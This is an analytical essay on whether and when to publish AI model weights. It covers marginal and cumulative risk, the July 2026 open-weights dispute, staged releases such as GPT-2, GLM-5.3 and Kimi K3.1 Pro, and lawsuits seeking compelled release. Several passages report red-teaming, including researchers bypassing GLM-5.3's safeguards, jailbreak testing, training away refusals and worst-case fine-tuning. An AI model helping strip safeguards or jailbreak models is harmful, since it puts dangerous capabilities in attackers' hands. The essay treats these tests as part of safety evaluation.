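One lasting harm of keeping weights closed is that power concentrates in a few firms. AI Frontiers pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI and Meta were both moving towards publishing older or weaker models while keeping their best ones closed, and called the likely result "digital feudalism". Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, says they might make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs". Businesses that rebuild their work around a rented model may find it hard to switch years later, even if someone publishes an equivalent.

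Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* argues that if American developers stop publishing, governments and startups elsewhere will build on Chinese models and keep to the standards that come with them. It cites the 41% of Hugging Face downloads that went to Chinese models over the past year, but acknowledges that this is weak evidence because many downloads never lead to a product. Part of the loss would also fall only on the United States, since a startup in Nairobi that builds on a Chinese model instead of an American one still has an open model.

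A government can also order the provider of a hosted model to cut off its customers, as happened in June 2026. A company running published weights on its own machines would have kept its access. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported in July that the restrictions were increasing businesses' interest in open alternatives.

Withholding weights also limits research. Some work on how models function internally is impossible without them, and Kapoor and colleagues add that closed developers regularly retire old models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment that used them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

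Finally, defenders may lack tools that attackers have. Anthropic and OpenAI had been choosing which organisations could use their strongest security models. In July the Trump administration began making that choice, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story. A White House official, however, said that the administration did not approve companies' releases. Whether the companies or the government choose, a small hospital or a town's water company is unlikely to get access.

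In the worked example with two periods, a permanent loss of more than 1 made publishing immediately the better choice, and a single serious break-in might cause a loss that large. With ten periods, waiting was worth 41 more than publishing immediately, so the permanent loss would have to exceed 41, about half of what the model would be worth after the wait.

A one-month test will rarely do that much harm. Firms do not gain a lasting hold over an economy because one model came out a month later, though they might if every developer kept its best models closed for ten years. The argument from concentration is therefore much stronger against a permanent gap between open and closed models than against a short delay, and people who use it to oppose a test before release have to show that the delay would become permanent.

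If a similar model is already public, publishing a new one adds little risk, but withholding it also forgoes little benefit. Suppose the new model adds only a share *h* of the harm in the two-period example and a share *b* of the benefit, because existing models already provide the rest. Publishing now is then worth 18*b* − 10*h* and waiting is worth 9*b*, so publishing now is better only if *h* is less than 0.9*b*. If existing models already provide half of the harm and half of the benefit, the developer should still wait, though the advantage of waiting is half as large.

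To justify publishing, a developer has to show that its model adds proportionally more good than harm. This is often plausible. A hospital that cannot send patients' records to an outside company gains a great deal from its first good open model, while a criminal who has already learned to jailbreak hosted models may gain less. But a developer who argues only that criminals can already do this still has to show how much the model would help legitimate users.

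### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American models at a much lower price. On 20 July Axios reported that US officials were looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises that report, the officials were considering limits on government purchasing and official security warnings rather than an outright ban. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) wrote that the administration was reportedly still considering a ban.

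The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI* (2026) reported that about two dozen companies and organisations signed on the first day, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI at first abstained but joined over the weekend. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

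The signatories concede that once released, "the weights are beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they deny that prohibition is the right response. They argue that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers use, and that many independent teams will find more flaws in a model than its maker would alone. They also argue that closed models are not safe by default, because someone can break into them or they can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories ask for evaluation, adversarial testing and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and they urge policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

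On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and whether the weights are public makes no difference to that risk. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, because guardrails and monitoring are difficult and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". But he argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

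He proposed three measures instead of a ban. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's model. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He accepted that the testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might agree to some of it because biological weapons threaten China too.

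Both sides had money at stake. Forlini pointed out that Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, and that companies such as Replit, which build products on other firms' models, want those models to be cheap. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its own business. The accusation of self-interest fits almost everyone involved, so it does little to settle who is right.

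Amodei and the signatories disagree less than their quarrel suggested. They all oppose a ban and accept that published weights cannot be recalled. One disagreement is over whether openness favours defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers. In biology, his example, a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories' examples come mostly from software, where a defender can run the model on its own code and release a fix within days. Each side may be right about its own example, which is why Kapoor and colleagues insist on naming the threat first.

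They also differ over when evidence of harm is needed. A government can wait for a "demonstrated" harm before acting against a hosted model, because it can then have the model switched off. If it waits that long with published weights, it can protect people only from the next model. The signatories' concession about control therefore weakens this part of their proposal, unless adversarial testing before release is enough to demonstrate a harm. If it is, their position is close to Amodei's, and the remaining questions are whether the tests should be compulsory and what should happen to a model that fails them. Alexander found Amodei's statement ambiguous on the second question, because Amodei supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" without making clear what should happen to those that soon will have them.

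Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on its main trade blacklist.

Alexander doubts that open weights can last, but would not spend any effort on stopping them now. He argues that governments are much more willing to react to disasters than to prepare for them, so the time to act is after the first serious harm, provided that it is not already a catastrophe. He thinks hacking clearly meets that condition, because criminals will do billions of dollars of damage and governments will step in long before the internet collapses. He is less sure about biological attacks, but notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of such attacks by non-state groups is zero. He argues that AI will make these attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and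 that a government would panic at the first small success.

Alexander himself raises the main difficulty. Such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be none before models can cause a catastrophe. Irreversibility adds another difficulty. By the time the government bans publication, the model used in the first attack will already be public, along with every other model that developers have published by then. Alexander's plan works only if none of those models can cause the catastrophe. It therefore depends on how many generations of models separate the first warning from the worst case, and his evidence for that gap is a history of attacks in which AI played no part.

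### When small additions accumulate

Even if each new model adds little risk to what already exists, the total may become unacceptable. Suppose each release adds 5% to the risk that existing models pose. Every developer can truthfully say that its model makes little difference, yet twenty releases multiply the risk by about 2.7. Ten developers who each publish two models a year would make that many releases in a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against the one before.

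The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* adds that a developer can pass any such test by making each step smaller while advancing at the same overall speed. It also gives the example of a laboratory that runs a 1% risk each month of starting a pandemic, which may not carry on just because another laboratory is equally careless.

Irreversibility makes the problem worse because a published model stays in the comparison for good, so one reckless release makes every later release of similar ability look harmless. A provider can withdraw a hosted model that proves too dangerous, which makes the standard for the next model stricter again. Closed developers have built a similar comparison into their own rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses safety frameworks that let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model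 with weaker ones. It found signs of such comparisons at six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

A commenter on the forum post answered this argument with a calculation about building dangerous AI, which also applies to publishing it. Suppose that each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and that the first to do so has only a 10% chance of making it safe. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds only about three percentage points, so stopping it alone would achieve very little, but an 89% chance of disaster is still unacceptable. A developer can use marginal risk to judge what difference its own decision makes, but anyone who can bind all developers at once should consider the total risk.

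Defenders of comparing a release with what is already available can keep the method but change the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether their baseline is a world without modern AI or the most dangerous models already available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends reporting increases in risk in absolute numbers, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. It also warns against including models that competitors have not yet released, because each company could then justify being reckless by saying that the others will be.

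A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because once a dangerous model is public, every later model of equal ability fails the test, even though blocking it would prevent hardly any harm. A regulator therefore needs to compare a release with the fixed baseline, to see how far total risk has risen, and with what is already available, to see what a refusal would achieve.

The total can also fall. Published weights stay public, but the harm they can do depends on how people have protected themselves. A model that finds holes in old software, for example, becomes less dangerous as people repair the software. Tse and colleagues account for this in their thresholds, so the same model may be too dangerous to publish in one year and acceptable in another. They also want developers to review periodically whether capabilities have grown enough to call for a different threshold.

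Suppose a regulator set a ceiling at twice the starting risk. If each release raised the risk by 5% and defences did not improve, the fourteenth release would pass and the fifteenth would not, although the two add almost the same amount. The fifteenth developer would complain of unfairness, as the last boat to reach a fishing ground does when the quota is full. Its complaint would be stronger if a developer in another country could publish an equivalent model the next day, because then the ceiling would not hold. NTIA pointed out in 2024 that risks would persist whatever the United States did if other capable countries did not restrict weights too.

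## The argument for releasing by stages

In a staged release, a developer first lets a few outside testers use its model, then paying customers, and only at the end gives everyone the weights. Until that last step, it can still stop, change the model or cut off access. Supporters want developers to learn what they can while they can still act on it.

The time between stages can be useful in three ways. The developer may learn something that persuades it not to publish, which is the option value described earlier. It may also use the time to strengthen safeguards. And if defenders get the model before attackers do, they can repair their software, which is worth doing even when the release date for the weights is already fixed.

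### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made staged release famous with GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company feared that people would use the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights, to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and phishing messages. It therefore released a much smaller version first. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and promised to review it in six months.

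| Date in 2019 | Largest version published | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | Announced the full model and withheld it |
| May | 355 million | Offered larger versions to outside researchers |
| 20 August | 774 million | Reported on the first six months, with four universities as research partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published the full model and its latest findings |

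Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The version with 355 million weights scored 6.07 out of 10, the next larger one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writings of white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists, and showed that it could produce propaganda for each. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could detect text from fine-tuned versions. OpenAI built its own detector, which recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI also watched for misuse and found people discussing it, but no strong evidence of much actual misuse.

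OpenAI said that the Cornell scores made it more inclined to publish the full model, because it was only slightly more credible than the version already public. This is the same comparison with existing models described in the previous section, but here OpenAI had published the existing model itself. The increase over the May version was more than four times as large. A developer that publishes a model in increasing sizes can make the last step look small by comparing each version only with the one before it.

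Many researchers disliked OpenAI's approach. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia and Caltech, accused the company of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton titled a blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". Others thought withholding the model was futile. Evidence soon supported their view: on 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI published its version more than ten weeks later.

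The critics were probably right that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. The nine months of staged release mostly provided reassurance, though some of it was weaker than it looked, because the fact that people didn't misuse a small model is weak evidence of what they will do with a larger one.

### Letting people use a model without handing it over

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages and could learn from each before deciding on the next, but each stage put another set of weights on the internet permanently.

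Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's 2019 report on the release, later described six levels of release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through an API, downloadable and fully open. The more open levels give the developer less control over risk but let more outsiders examine the model and bring their own perspectives to it. Staged release differs from the other levels because it is a way of moving between them over time.

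Toby Shevlane argued for the middle of that range in *Structured Access* (2022). He proposed that developers let people use and study an AI system in ways that prevent them from misusing it or getting the information needed to copy it. This usually means keeping the weights on the developer's servers and controlling who may do what with the model. If a developer uses structured access for every stage before publication, all of those stages are reversible, which was not true of the stages of GPT-2's release.

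Meta announced its first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. On 3 March somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Within ten days of the leak, a programmer had a version running on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford University had spent less than $600 fine-tuning a LLaMA model to follow instructions and had released a demonstration of it. Meta tried to have some copies taken down. In July it published the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

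The research-only stage lasted one week. It failed because any approved researcher could end it by leaking the weights. If a developer sends weights to 100 people and each has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. A leak makes the release irreversible before the developer has finished its tests, and defenders lose their head start. If Meta had let the researchers use the model on its own servers, they would have had no file to leak, but they also couldn't have done some of the research that needs the weights.

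A thief or a careless employee can still end a hosted stage by leaking the weights. A developer planning such a stage therefore needs to protect the weights as if it might never publish them, even if it has already announced a release date.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but withheld the weights for about two weeks. Baptista and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai had made GLM-5.3 by training the base model of GLM-5.2 further on longer and more varied tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that these included practice at finding security flaws, so Z.ai intended some improvement in cyber capability. But in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that this capability "developed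 faster than we expected".

| Z.ai's test results | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into working attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed in 2 hours / 6 hours, out of 869 tasks) | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 | 181 / 247 |

GLM-5.3 was about as good at finding flaws as a model that Anthropic lets only vetted organisations use. It was much worse at exploiting them, but that was the skill that had improved most. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reported that three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

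Selected security partners got the model first, in controlled settings. Subscribers paying $18 to $168 a month could also use it on Z.ai's servers before the weights were released. The weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). During the delay, Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence.

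Z.ai described three protections: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's activity, and training to reject malicious tasks. The first two run on Z.ai's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights gets only the third unless they build the others themselves. Z.ai also promised to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users in a "trusted access" programme. It can enforce that on its hosted model, but it acknowledged that it would not control how people modified or used the published one.

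It is much less clear what the two weeks changed. The model card lists many benchmark scores but no results from the safety review. Hugging Face users started discussions of GLM-5.3 with titles such as "More refusals than 5.2" and "Safety Maxxed to oblivion", which suggests that Z.ai did train the model to refuse more. But they were comparing it with the June model, so the change may date from before the delay. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, a month after the model was published, researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks.

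### Publishing a weaker model

Moonshot AI tried to reduce the danger by changing the model itself before publishing the weights, the last stage of the release. It opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users of its apps and API on 23 October 2026. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it promised the weights by 4 November, and it published them that day.

The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising as Moonshot trained it further. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

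It then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with its usual defences on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Within three attempts, the uncut version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the published version on 81.0%.

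Few developers have published a comparison like this, but the reduction is modest. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July, had solved 33.3%. The score rose by 48 points in about three months, and would have risen by 57 without the cuts. The discussion of safeguards below covers whether such cuts survive later fine-tuning.

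Even a small cut can matter if it changes how a model compares with what is already public. Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% on the same test for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash. The uncut Kimi would have beaten that score, but the published version did not. By that one measure, Moonshot avoided giving attackers a better free tool than they already had.

### The framework's three zones

Z.ai's framework, written with Concordia AI and published in November 2026, sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a "green" model's weights with ordinary precautions, provided the risk stays acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards. A "yellow" model's risks are tolerable only with further measures, such as staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting the model while the developer considers publishing its weights. The developer suspends or postpones the release of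 a "red" model.

Tse and colleagues set these thresholds lower for open weights than for hosted models, so an ability that is acceptable in a hosted model can be unacceptable in a published one. They argue that a developer should weigh together where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Publication increases the risk from the first two, because people can run the model anywhere and no one can restrict who uses it. A criminal does not need to know how to remove the safeguards, because one skilled team can remove them and share the altered model with everyone.

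The framework offers the least advice for a model that turns red after publication. Since the developer cannot recall it, Tse and colleagues write that the response must move to the "ecosystem". They look mainly to platforms that host models and companies that build on them, which can check users' identities and monitor use. They concede that restrictions on the original model often disappear when somebody uploads a modified copy, and that nobody has settled who is responsible when people alter an open model to do harm. The plan for a dangerous model after publication therefore depends on the cooperation of companies that did not decide to publish it.

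Staged release also poses a difficulty for models in the yellow zone, because restricted access may be what makes them tolerable, and the last stage removes the restriction. A yellow model should reach that stage only if something has made it green, such as a change to the model, better defences, or test results that lower the estimate of its risk, and not merely because time has passed. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release and say that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They do not say what the evaluations found, or which zone the model was in before and after. Z.ai helped to write the framework, so it was well placed to add this information.

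### Rules for the last step

Moonshot's test for publication is much simpler. It tries not to publish any model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro met this test because it remained behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months.

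OpenAI used a different test for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025. Its researchers first fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and described the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They judged that even then the model did not reach the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High" capability. OpenAI had postponed the release twice, the second time for more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave irreversibility as a reason.

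The main difference is that OpenAI's limit stays fixed until the company changes it, while Moonshot's rises whenever somebody else releases a stronger model. Moonshot's rule gives defenders about three months with a comparable model before attackers can download one. But it sets no maximum level of hacking ability for the models it allows to be published. A model that can attack 81% of the recent flaws in a test set passes because closed models do better, and one that could attack 99% might pass next year for the same reason.

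A closed model that has been public for three months may also give criminals less help than an open model of equal raw ability, because it runs behind its provider's filters and monitoring, which they have to get past each time. And because the rule counts only public models, Moonshot's timetable depends partly on when American companies release theirs. If those companies restrict a strong hacking model, Moonshot has to hold back too, but if they offer it to everyone behind heavy safeguards, Moonshot may publish something similar three months later with safeguards that users can remove.

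OpenAI's rule also has a drawback, since a fixed limit can block a model even when an equivalent one is already on the internet. But it requires the developer to assess how much harm people could do with the model, while Moonshot's rule leaves that assessment to whoever releases first.

### How much anyone can learn in two weeks

In two weeks, a well-prepared team can try thousands of known jailbreaks, train away the model's refusals and measure what the model then does on existing tests. That may be enough for a decision if the developer knows in advance which results would worry it.

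Independent testers have tended to need longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September, 20 days after publication. If CAISI had received GLM-5.3 on the day Z.ai announced it and worked as fast as it had on GLM-5.2, it would have finished on 5 September, eight days too late to affect the decision. It might have worked faster with a deadline, but a developer that wants an outside opinion before publication should probably allow a month, the same length as the voluntary testing period in President Trump's June order.

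Two weeks is even less adequate as a head start for defenders. Google's Project Zero normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before revealing its details. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (eWeek, 2026) reports that Z.ai launched a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. A volunteer who maintains one of those projects may not read a flaw report within two weeks, let alone write a fix and persuade everyone to install it.

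Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos in April gave defenders a longer head start. Fasano and colleagues say that participants in the restricted programme found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had access to similar models. This is Anthropic's account of its own policy, and finding flaws is only the first step in fixing them. But if this account is broadly right, the closed developer's months of restricted access helped defenders more than the open developer's two-week delay. The volunteers and small security teams that Z.ai says it wants to help were the least likely to have been included in Anthropic's programme.

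A short delay can still be worthwhile, though a developer can't claim to have learned in two weeks what takes three months to find out. Two weeks is a small part of the time for which a leading model is useful, so little is lost by waiting. Even a test that misses most dangers can then be worth running, as the longer version of the worked example showed.

### Stages that ended without publication

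The option value of holding back weights comes from the chance that the developer will decide not to publish them. OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot all later published the full weights of the models they had held back.

There are partial exceptions. In 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained his own version of GPT-2 and announced that he would publish it. He changed his mind after discussing the risks with people at OpenAI and elsewhere, partly because he did not want to set a precedent for undermining a developer that was trying to be careful. His model also turned out to be weaker than he had thought. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 in three sizes but delayed a fourth, with 34 billion weights, because it had not had enough time to test its safety. Meta never released that version, but it did not report finding a danger in it and had already published a larger one with 70 billion weights.

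Kimi K3 is a less encouraging example. Outside tests in July found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks, and Forkast pointed out that this ability would "soon be available to anyone who downloads the weights". Moonshot published the weights despite the test results. It had a reasonable defence, because in joint US and UK tests the model never achieved the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20.

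A few cases cannot show that staged release never stops a developer from publishing a model's weights. Developers who find a serious problem early may never announce the model, so outsiders hear mostly about models that passed. Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro also show that testing can change what a developer publishes, even if it doesn't prevent the release.

However, announcing a release date makes stopping harder. Once customers and investors expect the weights by 4 November, the company would have to explain an embarrassing delay if it missed the date. A developer could reduce this pressure by instead announcing which test results would lead it to withhold the weights, and committing to publish the results either way. Z.ai's two-week wait would be much stronger evidence of caution if the company had said beforehand what could have made it wait much longer.

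### Who gains from the delay

Developers also have a commercial reason to host a model first. While the weights are private, anyone who wants to use the model has to pay its maker. After publication, other companies can run it on their own servers and charge less for it.

Z.ai had released a model in stages before, without mentioning safety. It announced GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026 but at first offered it only through its paid coding service, as The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) noted the next day. It published the weights on 16 June. Moonshot also sold access to K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing it. Z.ai needed the money more than most. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea, quoted in eWeek, described the company as being on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing".

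The habit of selling access first explains only part of the delay, since GLM-5.3's weights took 14 days to appear and GLM-5.2's took three. Commercial motives also don't fully explain Moonshot's cuts, which removed an ability that some paying customers would have wanted. Governments may have had some influence as well, because a company that expects new export controls has good reason to show restraint. In the week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws.

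The new licence for GLM-5.3 is equally hard to interpret. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, says that the licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. These companies could do the most to check their users for misuse, but they are also the cloud providers most able to undercut Z.ai's prices. A small company with no security staff can host the model without any review.

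## The argument for ordering release, and precedents for compelled disclosure

OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot each chose when to publish their models' weights. A court could instead order a developer to publish weights against its wishes. No court appears to have done so, but Elon Musk has asked a court for something close to it, and US law has several times forced companies to disclose information that was secret, dangerous or both.

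### Why a court might order release

Courts usually award money when someone breaks a promise. When money would be a poor substitute, as it is for the buyer of a particular house, they order specific performance, which means making the person do what he promised. A developer's promise to its donors that it will share its technology with everyone fits this exception quite well. Most of the people who would have used the technology are not in court, nobody can calculate what each of them lost, and damages paid to a donor would give them nothing. A rich company might also prefer to pay damages and keep its model private.

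A second ground for ordering release is that taxpayers who helped to pay for a model have a claim to use it. US law recognises a weak version of this claim in the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets universities and companies own the inventions they make with federal grants. If the owner does not bring the invention into use, the agency that paid for it can "march in" and make the owner license it to others. No agency did so in the law's first four decades. The power also covers inventions that can be patented, so it is not clear that it would cover a file of weights.

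A developer may also have broken a licence that required it to share any model it built from the licensed material. Or it may have gained its lead by illegally shutting out competitors. Making it share what it gained could then restore competition faster than a fine would.

Each of these grounds concerns what the developer owes, and none shows that the model is safe to publish. A donor, for example, may be entitled to the release of a model that could help someone attack a power grid. A judge who accepted the donor's claim would still have to consider how publication would affect people outside the case.

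Supporters of such orders can reply that refusing them is often irreversible too. A leading model is useful for perhaps a year or two, and lawsuits take longer. If a court will order nothing until every appeal is over, a developer can break its promise, lose the case, and still keep the model to itself until it is no longer useful.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped to found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and left its board three years later. On 29 February 2024, when he had a competing AI company, he sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, in a California state court. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" when they set up the laboratory. Under this agreement, OpenAI would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, not shareholders. It would make its technology open-source except where safety weighed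 against that, and would not keep it secret for commercial advantage. Musk wrote that he had contributed tens of millions of dollars in return. He also argued that the public had paid a share, because tax relief gives donors back about 50 cents of every dollar they donate.

He asked for specific performance, including an order that OpenAI continue its "long-standing practice" of making its research and technology "available to the public". If the court refused, he wanted OpenAI to pay back his contributions and the amount the public had lost. This fallback slightly weakened his main request because it implied that a court could put a price on the public's loss.

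It is unclear whether the order would have covered weights, which Musk's request did not mention. He objected that OpenAI had kept GPT-4's architecture, hardware and training method secret and charged people to use the model. He objected much less to GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had also kept private and licensed only to Microsoft, because OpenAI had published a detailed paper that enabled others to build similar models. By that standard, OpenAI might have kept its promise by publishing a good enough paper on GPT-4, without releasing the weights.

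The exception for safety would have been even harder to apply. Musk alleged that OpenAI kept GPT-4 secret mainly for commercial reasons. But a company can have a commercial motive for hiding a model that is also dangerous, and a judge would have to decide whether the danger was serious enough to excuse the secrecy, probably again for every new model. In the same document, Musk himself described artificial general intelligence, a machine about as versatile as a human, as perhaps the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and claimed that GPT-4 was already an example of it. He wanted it opened anyway because he thought such a machine was most dangerous in the hands of a closed, profit-seeking company.

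OpenAI denied that there was any such agreement. In *Defendants’ Application for Complex Designation* (2024), filed six days after the complaint, its lawyers wrote that the documents Musk relied on, a certificate of incorporation and a few emails, contained no promises to him. The certificate commits OpenAI only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which leaves it a lot of discretion. OpenAI also published a January 2016 email to Musk from its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the technology advanced and that it was fine not to share the science, and Musk replied "Yup".

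Musk dropped the state case in June 2024 and filed a larger one in federal court that August. He asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company by issuing a preliminary injunction, an order that holds a situation in place until the case is decided. The Northern District of California (2025) denied the request on 4 March 2025. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She offered an early trial on that question because of the public interest at stake, but expected the rest of the case to take until 2027 or 2028.

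Openness then almost disappeared from the lawsuit. In January 2026, when the judge required Musk to list the remedies he wanted, he specified only money, more than $100 billion from the OpenAI non-profit to himself. On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, Musk (2026) gave up any payment to himself in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* and said he would seek five kinds of order. He wanted the judge to remove Altman and Brockman, return their gains and everyone else's to the charity, and undo OpenAI's restructuring. A permanent injunction would require OpenAI and any successor to honour its original commitments, including "safety-first AI development" and "open research". The court would also have continuing authority over any "future product release" that affected those commitments, with penalties for contempt.

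Musk did not explain what OpenAI should do when the two commitments conflict, as they would whenever its researchers discovered something dangerous, so the injunction would have left that decision to the judge.

OpenAI's lawyers answered on 10 April that the proposed supervision was "not remotely administrable", because a federal judge would have to police business decisions indefinitely with no principle to limit the task (OpenAI, 2026). They said it would also displace the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI as a charity and had spent more than a year reviewing the restructuring before approving it. They added that Musk had never asked for such an injunction in his federal complaint.

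The objection about supervision is a good one against an order that covers every future release, but it is much weaker against an order to publish one particular model, since a judge can easily check whether a file is on the internet. Unfortunately, the narrower order is also the one that no later court can reverse. A judge could make the broader order more workable by appointing an expert to monitor compliance. Musk cited a precedent for this, the independent overseer who monitored the J. Paul Getty Trust after financial misconduct by its head.

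After a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to the verdict form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI made a binding promise to be open, or whether a judge could enforce such a promise by ordering publication.

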